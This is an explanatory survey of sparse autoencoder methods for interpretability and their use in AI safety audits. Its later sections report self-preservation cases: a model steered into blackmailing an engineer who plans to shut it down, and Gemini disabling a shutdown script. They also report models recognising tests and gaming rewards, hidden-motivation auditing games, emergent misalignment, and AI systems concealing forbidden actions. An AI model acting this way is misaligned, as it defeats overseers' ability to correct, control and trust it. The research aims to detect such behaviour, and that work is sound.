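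They then ran the method without labels on a BatchTopK SAE for layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 64. It recovered separate groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a curve nobody had been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. This discovery is the best argument for the method, because researchers can't write test prompts for a concept they haven't thought of.

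There is also some evidence that groups of latents are more stable than individual latents. Across different types of SAE, the latents' joint activity on any one manifold matched well, even though their individual directions matched poorly.

However, Bhalla and colleagues call the approach "a workaround, not a solution". Some latents respond to several concepts, which links groups that should be separate. Dilution, the regime they found in Llama, is also the hardest case because its mixed couplings don't form clear communities. They therefore keep a group only if a few directions account for most of its activity. Even then, the clearest plots came from projecting the model's original activations onto the space spanned by a group's directions. Reconstructions from the latents' values were less faithful, so a group is more useful for finding the curve than for determining a position on it.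 Goodfire reported that it was developing architectures to find manifolds directly.

### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs change the training objective but keep one direction per latent. Bussmann and colleagues add up the reconstruction errors of several nested dictionaries:

L = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

where x̂₁ uses only the first and smallest block of latents, x̂₂ uses the first two blocks, and so on.

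The earlier example of "short" shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the "starts with S" latent but not the "short" latent. If the S latent fires at 1 on "short", the inner reconstruction misses only f₂, and the squared error is 1. If the "short" latent has absorbed the S feature, the inner reconstruction is zero and the squared error is 2. Absorption still lowers an L1 penalty by 0.59λ, but it now adds 1 to the reconstruction error.

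On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the researchers trained a dictionary of 65,536 latents with four smaller ones inside it, the smallest with 2,048. These are the results with 40 active latents per token:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Explained variance | 70% | 72% |

This is strong evidence that the flat training objective causes most of the absorption that the first-letter test measures, and that one-dimensional latents don't make absorption inevitable. The model's predictions got worse by less than the lower explained variance suggests. At higher L0s, inserting either SAE raised the loss by about the same amount.

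The comparison used equal amounts of data, but the nested dictionaries took about 50 percent longer to train. Extra training seems unlikely to have reduced absorption in the BatchTopK SAE, because absorption lowers its loss.

Nesting doesn't solve the other problems. The inner dictionaries are still subject to hedging, and *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* points out that the problem the 2025 paper started with remains, since nothing guarantees that the same useful latents will recur across training runs or sparsity levels. Curves also remain split, as Matryoshka SAEs were among the five types whose average score on Llama placed them in the dilution regime. Nesting could add redundancy, because an inner dictionary might cover a circle with four broad latents while an outer one adds 24 narrow ones.

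### A step-by-step encoder

Another possibility is that the dictionary is good enough but the encoder selects poorly from it. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) replaces the one-step encoder with matching pursuit, the greedy search behind the theorem on subspace capture, and trains the dictionary together with it.

After each step of the search, the remainder of the activation is perpendicular to the direction just used. This suits a hierarchy in which general and specific concepts lie in perpendicular directions. Once the encoder has subtracted the "animal" component, it can detect "dog" in the remainder without interference from "animal".

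Costa and colleagues tested this on an artificial tree of 20 features, with 11 parents, three of which had three children each. When features on the same level overlapped only slightly, ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed parents into children. A Matryoshka SAE kept the levels apart but gave siblings a false negative similarity. The matching-pursuit SAE recovered the relationships both between levels and among siblings, but it also degraded when the overlap was high. This supports the view that a one-step encoder contributes to absorption, although the test data had exactly the structure the new encoder was designed for.

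On four image models, the matching-pursuit SAE reconstructed activations better than the other SAEs at the same sparsity. It also kept improving when the researchers allowed it more steps after training, whereas changing k could make TopK SAEs worse. Costa and colleagues suggest that the method may recover some of the nonlinear error that ordinary SAEs leave behind. But Engels, Smith and Tegmark had already tried a similar search on a language model, using a fixed Gemma dictionary, and it barely reduced that error. Training the dictionary along with the search might do better, but the published results on language models are only preliminary.

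A better encoder doesn't stop a dictionary from tiling a circle with many directions either. Suppose 24 directions are evenly spaced around a circle. To reconstruct a point on it, matching pursuit first picks the nearest direction. The remainder is perpendicular to that direction, and another direction in the dictionary matches it exactly, so two steps reconstruct the point perfectly. Four evenly spaced directions would also do this in two steps. Both dictionaries have the same loss, so minimizing it doesn't favor the smaller one. If matching pursuit can take only one step per circle, 24 directions reconstruct points more accurately than four.

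The method is also slower because it compares the remainder with the whole dictionary once for every active latent. Costa and colleagues present it as a way to test assumptions rather than as a better SAE.

### Latents with several dimensions

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, drop the assumption most directly related to curves, that each latent has one direction. They first prove how expensive it is. Suppose a feature fills a patch of a sphere in d dimensions, and an SAE may use only k directions at once, where k is less than d. To keep the error below ε everywhere, the number of directions must grow at least in proportion to

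(1/ε)^((d − k)/k)

For a circle with one active latent, the exponent is 1, so halving the error takes twice as many directions, which agrees with the earlier calculation. In eight dimensions, halving the error multiplies the bound by 128 with one active latent, by 8 with two and by 2 with four. With eight active latents, eight directions are enough to eliminate the error.

Even with enough active latents, splitting a feature can still lower the loss, as the L1 penalties for the circle showed. Dalili and Mahdavi prove this for features with more dimensions too. Their proof, which doesn't cover TopK, shows that adding another direction in the same subspace can lower the loss even when perpendicular directions already span the feature.

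SASA gives each latent a small subspace instead of a single direction. For each token, the encoder selects a few of these subspaces, and the coordinates inside each selected one can vary freely. The sparsity penalty depends on how many subspaces are active, so using a second dimension of an active subspace doesn't increase it. Another penalty discourages the use of more dimensions than necessary within each subspace.

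On layer 8 of Mistral 7B, 77 latents from an ordinary SAE and 8 SASA groups were selected for comparison because they responded to month names. The 12 most important latents supplied 28 percent of the activity among the 77, while the 2 most important groups supplied 67 percent of the activity among the 8. The averages for the 12 months formed a complete ring, in calendar order, inside a single SASA group.

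This is the most direct evidence that the one-direction rule is partly why SAEs split curves. The counts aren't directly comparable, because a group contains several numbers and a latent only one. But a reader who examines the main group can see the ring without working out which latents belong together.

SASA also reduced absorption in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. The researchers matched the budgets of SASA and the SAE in GPT-2. There, SASA had less absorption for families of concepts and predicted their members more accurately from a few coordinates, but the SAE reconstructed activations better.

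A group's subspace can hold unrelated features that happen to occur together as easily as it can hold a circle. Like the weekdays, the months could be isolated points arranged in a ring. Researchers would still need to apply a test like the one for irreducible features and then run interventions.

Block-sparse featurizers also select whole groups of directions. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, a 2026 study of images, credits them with better manifold recovery and shorter descriptions of activations. Its own method adds guidance from labelled objects to make the groups more coherent. In a comparison of four methods with 75 groups each, the guided version's groups were the most consistent in what they responded to. For example, one group fired on baseball gloves in six different pictures. The improvement from guidance suggests that grouping directions doesn't by itself guarantee a clear meaning.

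### Bilinear autoencoders

Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, change what the autoencoder reconstructs. Their target is a table of the products of every pair of numbers in the activation. The activation (3, 1), for example, becomes

| | 3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **3** | 9 | 3 |
| **1** | 3 | 1 |

For an activation with 1,024 numbers, the table has about a million entries, but an algebraic shortcut lets the researchers train without building it.

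Each latent is now a quadratic function of the activation. The simplest kind squares a single score, and a composite latent adds up several squares. This lets one latent detect an entire circle. If w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular directions in the circle's plane, then at angle θ

(w₁ · x)² + (w₂ · x)² = cos²θ + sin²θ = 1

The latent has the same value at every point on the circle and is zero when the circle is absent. No ordinary latent can do this, because no single direction has a positive dot product with every point on a circle centred on zero.

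Since the latent's formula is fixed, researchers can find the plane from the weights, without running any text through the model. They then project activations onto the plane to see what shape they form. Dooms and Gauderis found an off-centre circle for the first digits of years and a triangle for shades of meaning of "new".

Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, let training choose which directions to combine. Their main tests used Qwen 3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters, and each autoencoder had 8,192 latents built from 16,384 shared directions. Composite latents, which combined about 16 of these directions on average, reconstructed activations better than latents with one direction each. Most composites needed five dimensions or fewer, and many needed only one.

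The researchers say that one composite latent can achieve compact subspace capture of a circle. The latent identifies the right plane, but its value doesn't give the position on the circle. On its own, it reproduces only the part of the table that is the same at every angle, which accounts for half of the table's squared size. Even the complete table is the same for an activation and its opposite. For example, (3, 1) and (−3, −1) have the same products. On a circle of months centred on zero, January and July would be identical unless something else in the activation separated them. The pictures show the positions because they use the original activations, much as the clearest plots of SAE groups do.

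There is also limited evidence on how common curves are. When Dooms and colleagues let latents combine directions without restriction, most latents used many dimensions. The number of dimensions a latent uses therefore depends partly on the restriction researchers impose, just as an SAE's straight latents reflect its design.

The bilinear autoencoders usually had lower error than a TopK SAE with 32 active latents, after a correction for the different targets. But they have no fixed limit on active latents, so the comparison wasn't at equal sparsity. When autoencoders differed only in the strength of their sparsity penalty, their individual latents agreed by 15 to 50 percent, while their overall spaces agreed by more than 90 percent at similar sparsity levels. Similarly, the unstable latents in GPT-2 changed direction between seeds but stayed in much the same subspace. Dooms and colleagues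 have not yet tested whether removing a latent changes the model's behaviour as its label predicts.

### Using word order or the model's weights

An ordinary SAE encodes each token separately, although the topic of a passage usually lasts for many tokens. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) uses the order of the tokens during training to find these longer-lasting features. This could help separate the subject of a paragraph from the spelling of the current word. However, each latent still has one direction, so the change does not make curved structures, such as a ring of weekdays, easier to read.

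Parameter decomposition splits a model's weights instead of its activations. It looks for simpler components that add up to the weight matrices, with only a few needed to reproduce the model's output on any one input. This approach follows from Chughtai and Bushnaq's objection that activations don't show which structure a model uses. In the example of an MLP that rotates a plane, one component could contain the whole rotation, because the same weights handle every point. In the example of ten neurons that together compute x², all ten could belong to one component.

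The first demonstrations, in 2025, used toy networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew. These tests support the idea in principle, but they can't show that the method finds readable components in a large language model.

### How far the tests go

The redesigned methods have had much less testing than SAEs, and mostly on small models:

| Method | Language models in these studies | Comparison with ordinary SAEs |
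|---|---|---|
| Ising grouping (Bhalla and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | Works on an existing SAE |
| Matryoshka (Bussmann and colleagues) | A four-layer model and Gemma-2-2B | Same data, about 50% more training time |
| Matching pursuit (Costa and colleagues) | Preliminary tests only | Same sparsity, slower encoder |
| SASA (Dalili and Mahdavi) | GPT-2 and Mistral 7B | Matched budget on GPT-2 |
| Bilinear (Dooms and colleagues) | Three models of up to about 1 billion parameters | Different target, sparsity not matched |

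The diagnosis of absorption has the firmest support, because changing the objective reduced absorption about tenfold on a real model, with a known tradeoff. For curves, SASA is promising, but its best example is the months, which have only 12 values. The character count has many values, so it would be a harder test. Researchers could give an SAE and a group-based method the same training budget and the same number of active coordinates, then check how many units each needs to recover the count and whether changing those units moves the line break.

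## Performance on practical tasks and use in laboratories

An SAE that splits a curve into pieces might still be good enough to detect harmful requests or to change how a model answers. In 2025, several groups compared SAEs on such tasks with simple methods that learn from labelled examples, and the SAEs usually did worse. SAEs have done better at finding things in a model that nobody had thought to label.

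### Detecting known concepts

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built *AxBench* to compare ways of detecting and steering concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They drew the concepts, in sets of 500, from automatically written descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each concept came with a latent that supposedly represented it. The simplest alternative to the SAEs was difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it and uses the result as a direction. Difference-in-means distinguished the two kinds of text with an average AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.70 for the SAE latents.

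Much of that gap came from bad descriptions. When the researchers chose each latent with labelled examples instead, the AUC rose to about 0.9. Most of the concepts therefore had a usable latent in the dictionary, but the descriptions often pointed to the wrong one.

SAEs seemed more likely to help when labelled data is scarce or unreliable, because a classifier that reads only a few meaningful latents has less opportunity to fit noise. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), using 113 classification datasets and four difficult conditions: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. To see whether SAEs added anything to ordinary classifiers, they chose the method that did best on held-out examples for each dataset, first from the ordinary classifiers alone and then with SAE classifiers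 included, and compared the test scores. SAEs won on some individual datasets, but including them did not consistently improve the scores.

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on something closer to a real safety task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They trained classifiers, then tested them on different kinds of prompts, including jailbreaks, which are written to get around a model's safety training. A linear probe on the activations was nearly perfect on both the familiar and the new prompts. No single SAE latent could fit even the training data, and a classifier using about 20 latents fit it but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts.

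Absorption could produce this pattern. Suppose all harmful requests share a direction g, and each kind of harm adds its own direction s, so a request about weapons has the activation g + s₁ and one about fraud has g + s₂. If specific latents have absorbed g, the autoencoder has separate latents for weapons, fraud and poisons. A classifier trained only on weapons and fraud will rely on the first two latents and miss requests about poisons. A linear probe along g responds equally to all three.

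The SAE classifier also did worse because the SAE's reconstructions were missing information. The researchers trained linear probes on the reconstructions, which doesn't require choosing latents, and these probes also did worse on new prompts than probes trained on the original activations. Training an SAE on chat data closed about half of the gap between the SAE classifier and the linear probe, so part of the problem was that the original SAE had been trained on the wrong kind of text.

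The team cautioned that this was a case study of one task and that SAEs could still be useful for exploring a model. The result is also weak evidence about how SAEs handle curved structure, because a single direction was enough to detect harmful intent. Absorption, merged features and reconstruction error can all make an SAE-based classifier worse even when a single direction represents the concept.

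Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, says the team had expected a sparse, interpretable classifier to generalise better than a dense one, but this turned out to be mostly false. It also mentions similarly poor results on unlearning, the task of removing particular knowledge from a model.

### Steering with one latent

In the steering half of *AxBench*, a model had to follow an ordinary instruction while a method pushed it towards a concept. A language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is zero if any of them is zero. A method therefore scores poorly if it pushes too weakly for the concept to appear or so strongly that the text becomes incoherent.

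On steering, SAE latents scored 0.17 on average, compared with 0.24 for difference-in-means and 0.89 for asking for the concept in the prompt. Choosing latents with labelled examples had greatly improved detection but did not improve steering.

Curved features are one reason why the strength of a push is hard to get right. Put the days of the week on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0° and Thursday at 154°. If a latent's decoder direction points at Thursday, steering with it at strength t adds t times that direction to Monday's activation:

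| Strength t | Angle reached | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 1 |
| 1 | 77° | 0.45 |
| 2 | 133° | 1.18 |
| 5 | 148° | 4.12 |

At strength 1, the activation is between Tuesday and Wednesday and less than half as far from the circle's center as a real weekday. At strength 5, its angle is almost right, but it is four times as far out as a real weekday. No strength reaches Thursday's point, because Monday's contribution remains. To reach it, someone would have to turn the Monday latent down to zero and the Thursday latent up to 1, which requires knowing that both belong to the same circle.

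How much harm this does depends on how the later layers treat activations off the curve. The weekday experiments gave mixed evidence. Moving activations off the curve made Llama 3.1 8B's outputs less normal, but Mistral 7B's answers depended mainly on the angle.

The geometry also can't explain why SAEs did worse than difference-in-means, since that method also steers in a straight line. For a circle centred on zero, the average of the Thursday examples minus the average of everything else points in the same direction as an ideal Thursday latent, so steering with either moves activations off the circle in the same way. Off-curve steering could explain why both methods scored so far below prompting, but *AxBench* wasn't designed to test that.

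### Latents that respond without acting

Another reason for poor steering is that a latent can respond to a concept without making the model produce it. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored each latent on how well it matches the text that activates it and on how much it affects the model's output. Latents seldom scored highly on both. Filtering out latents with little effect on the output made SAE steering two to three times as effective, which brought it close to methods trained on labelled examples. This reverses part of the *AxBench* result, because the dictionaries contained better directions for steering than those used in the benchmark.

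In May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner at Anthropic found a similar problem with the latents of a cross-layer transcoder. They asked a model for the colour of grass in one word. Two latents in its middle layers were active on the same token, had similar example texts about green, and promoted similar output words. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

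The researchers found the difference by looking at which later latents each one influences. The latent that changed the answer feeds into latents for naming colours, including one that makes the model output "green". The other feeds into latents for hexadecimal colour codes, the six-character codes used in web pages. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green and suppressed this second latent, the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

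To test whether this information helps in general, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, only one latent could steer the model on a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates, and the researchers scored the correct latent's position from 0 (first) to 1 (last), so random ranking would average 0.5. With only the texts that activate each latent, which is the usual basis for labelling latents, Opus scored 0.457, barely better than guessing. Adding each latent's main connections to later latents improved the score to 0.381, and adding the output words each latent promotes improved it further to 0.355.

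The improvement is modest, and ten groups is a small sample. The researchers had also chosen groups in which labels were likely to mislead. But the same problem appeared in a higher-stakes test, which gives an AI assistant the chance to blackmail an engineer after it learns that he plans to shut it down. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the test and refuses. Among several latents related to desperation, only one made the model blackmail the engineer when the researchers strengthened it. It was also the only one whose connections suggested acting on desperation instead of describing it. An auditor who monitored one of the other desperation latents could miss the behaviour.

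### Discovering unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) summarise their conclusion from the mixed results in their paper's title, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. If researchers already know which concept they want, they can collect examples of it and train a direction for it. An SAE learns its directions by minimising reconstruction error over all kinds of text, so there is little reason to expect one of them to work better. If researchers don't have a concept in mind, they can't label examples of it, but they can look through the SAE's latents for candidates.

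Discovery also tolerates more errors. A latent that fires on only half of the cases it should is a poor detector, but it can still suggest a hypothesis for researchers to test by other means. For example, the ten character-count latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku were only fragments of a curve, but they still led researchers to it. However, failing to find a latent for a concept is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it, because an SAE trained from another seed might have had one.

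In another example, Obeso and Ferrando were studying hallucinations when they came across latents they had not set out to find. Some seemed to fire on names only when the model could recall facts about them, and others only when it could not. According to Google DeepMind, steering with these latents could make a model invent an answer instead of saying "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to an easy question.

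OpenAI used an SAE to trace the source of emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or incorrect health advice, can behave badly on unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared the latents of GPT-4o before and after such training. One that had become more active was a "toxic persona" latent, which responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Once the comparison had identified this latent, they could also use it to change the model's behaviour. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced them.

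The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 targeted a concept that was already known, the model's awareness of being tested. According to Google DeepMind, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0 percent because the model had become good at recognising tests and then chose the most ethical action. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for that awareness, the rate rose to about 8 percent. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it despite years of work on them.

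Even this result had to be interpreted carefully, because a steering vector can have side effects that look like misbehaviour. Several vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested but didn't lead to blackmail, so the team needed further work to find out what each one had changed.

### Describing activations in words

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which does not use a dictionary. It turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, then rebuilds the activation from the text alone. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes two objections to SAEs that NLAs are meant to address. An SAE can only express an activation as a weighted sum of a fixed set of latents, which may have gaps, and somebody still has to work out what each latent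 means.

An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the activation verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes an explanation. The second, the activation reconstructor, reads the explanation and produces an activation. Training minimises

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where h is the original activation, z is the explanation and AR(z) is the reconstruction. This is the same kind of error that an SAE minimises, with text in place of the list of active latents.

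The reconstructor can learn by ordinary regression because both its input and its target are known. The verbalizer outputs separate words, which can't be adjusted gradually, so it learns by reinforcement learning instead. It writes several explanations for each activation, and each explanation receives a higher reward the smaller its reconstruction error.

This loss doesn't require the text to make sense to people, so the two models could in principle develop a private code that rebuilds activations well but reads as nonsense. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text that had produced each activation. They also added a penalty in later training to keep the explanations readable. The initial training alone gave an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. These figures aren't directly comparable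 with those for SAEs, because the researchers rescaled every activation to length 1, which removes all differences in intensity.

Good reconstruction therefore doesn't prove that an explanation is true, so the researchers tested some explanations by changing them. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The explanation of the activation at the end of the line repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the explanation, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. When the added difference was large enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes. The change worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd, but it shows that the explanation had captured something the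 model uses.

The most serious limitation of NLAs is that their explanations contain fabricated details. One explanation for the carrot couplet quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, such claims usually fit the theme of the text but get the details wrong. An explanation for a text about a historical dynasty might name a king whom the text never mentions. Claims that recur in the explanations for several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

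This is a particular problem for curved features. In principle, a short phrase can specify a position on a curve. For example, "42 characters into the line" identifies one point on Haiku's counting curve, which an SAE needs two latents with the right strengths to represent. But a reader who can trust only the theme of the phrase learns that the model is tracking its position in the line, and can't rely on the number.

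### Audits with natural language autoencoders

NLAs have helped researchers find out why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. The explanations suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. One prompt that received a Russian reply mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The explanations led them to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

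Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also uses NLAs to look for suspicions that a model doesn't express. In 16 percent of cases on a test of destructive coding actions, it reports signs that the model was aware of being tested, although the model never mentioned this. The figure was 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, and below 1 percent in real conversations whose users had agreed to share them. Nobody can check these percentages directly, since the model's beliefs aren't observable. But they are higher on tests than in real conversations, as expected, and rewriting a test to be more realistic lowers them.

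The best comparison of NLAs with SAEs comes from an auditing game. Researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden motivation that causes dozens of strange habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. An automated auditor wins if it identifies that motivation. In earlier rounds, interpretability tools had helped auditors win by leading them to the training data responsible. This time, the auditor had no access to that data, and the researchers trained both the NLAs and the SAEs only on generic text.

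The auditor won 12 to 15 percent of the time with NLAs and less than 3 percent of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. Anthropic says this result calls for caution because the game is a single artificial case. The result also doesn't show why SAEs helped so little. Their latents might have missed the hidden motivation, or might have represented it in a form the auditor couldn't recognise.

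NLAs also take a lot of compute. They generate hundreds of tokens for every activation they explain, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript at 300 tokens each would take three million tokens. Anthropic considers them impractical for large-scale monitoring during training. A linear probe needs only one multiplication and addition for each number in the activation, which makes it far better suited to monitoring for a known problem.

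### Changes of course at two laboratories

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, hoping to find an interpretable description of any activation. The team reported that it learned little about whether this was possible in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*. New designs lowered the reconstruction error at a given sparsity, but nobody knew how a lower error affected an SAE's usefulness, or how low it needed to be. The team learned much more from practical tasks such as probing. It deprioritised SAE research because the method did not seem useful enough to justify the amount of work the field was putting into it, though the team still considered it a powerful tool for discovery.

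By December 2025, the team had gone further and given up the near-complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as its main goal. Its reasons included:

- Newer models show behaviour worth studying directly, such as recognising tests and gaming their rewards.
- Progress on ambitious reverse-engineering had been disappointing, at DeepMind and elsewhere. One example was the SAE's approximation error, which showed no sign of going away.
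- Most existing techniques struggle with large models that act over many steps and write long chains of reasoning.

The team now chooses a concrete problem, tries the simplest methods first and develops new ones only if those fail. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied, and they never needed to examine its activations. The team still thinks reverse-engineering has some use, and it remains interested in SAE research with a practical goal, such as uncovering hidden motives in an auditing game.

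Anthropic continued to work on SAEs. In June 2026, researchers in its fellows programme introduced a version that works on averages over whole turns of a conversation, and described SAEs as a valuable tool. The long-term goal of the company's interpretability team had been to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. But on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted over the past year towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing how models think at other levels of abstraction.

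Lindsey attributes the shift to several developments, including a growing need for interpretability in current safety work. One reason for this need is that written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to what a model is doing, which makes methods that inspect activations directly more urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The other reason is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems or tried to conceal forbidden actions. To explain such an incident, investigators often need to know what the model was representing when it acted and which parts of its context influenced the decision.
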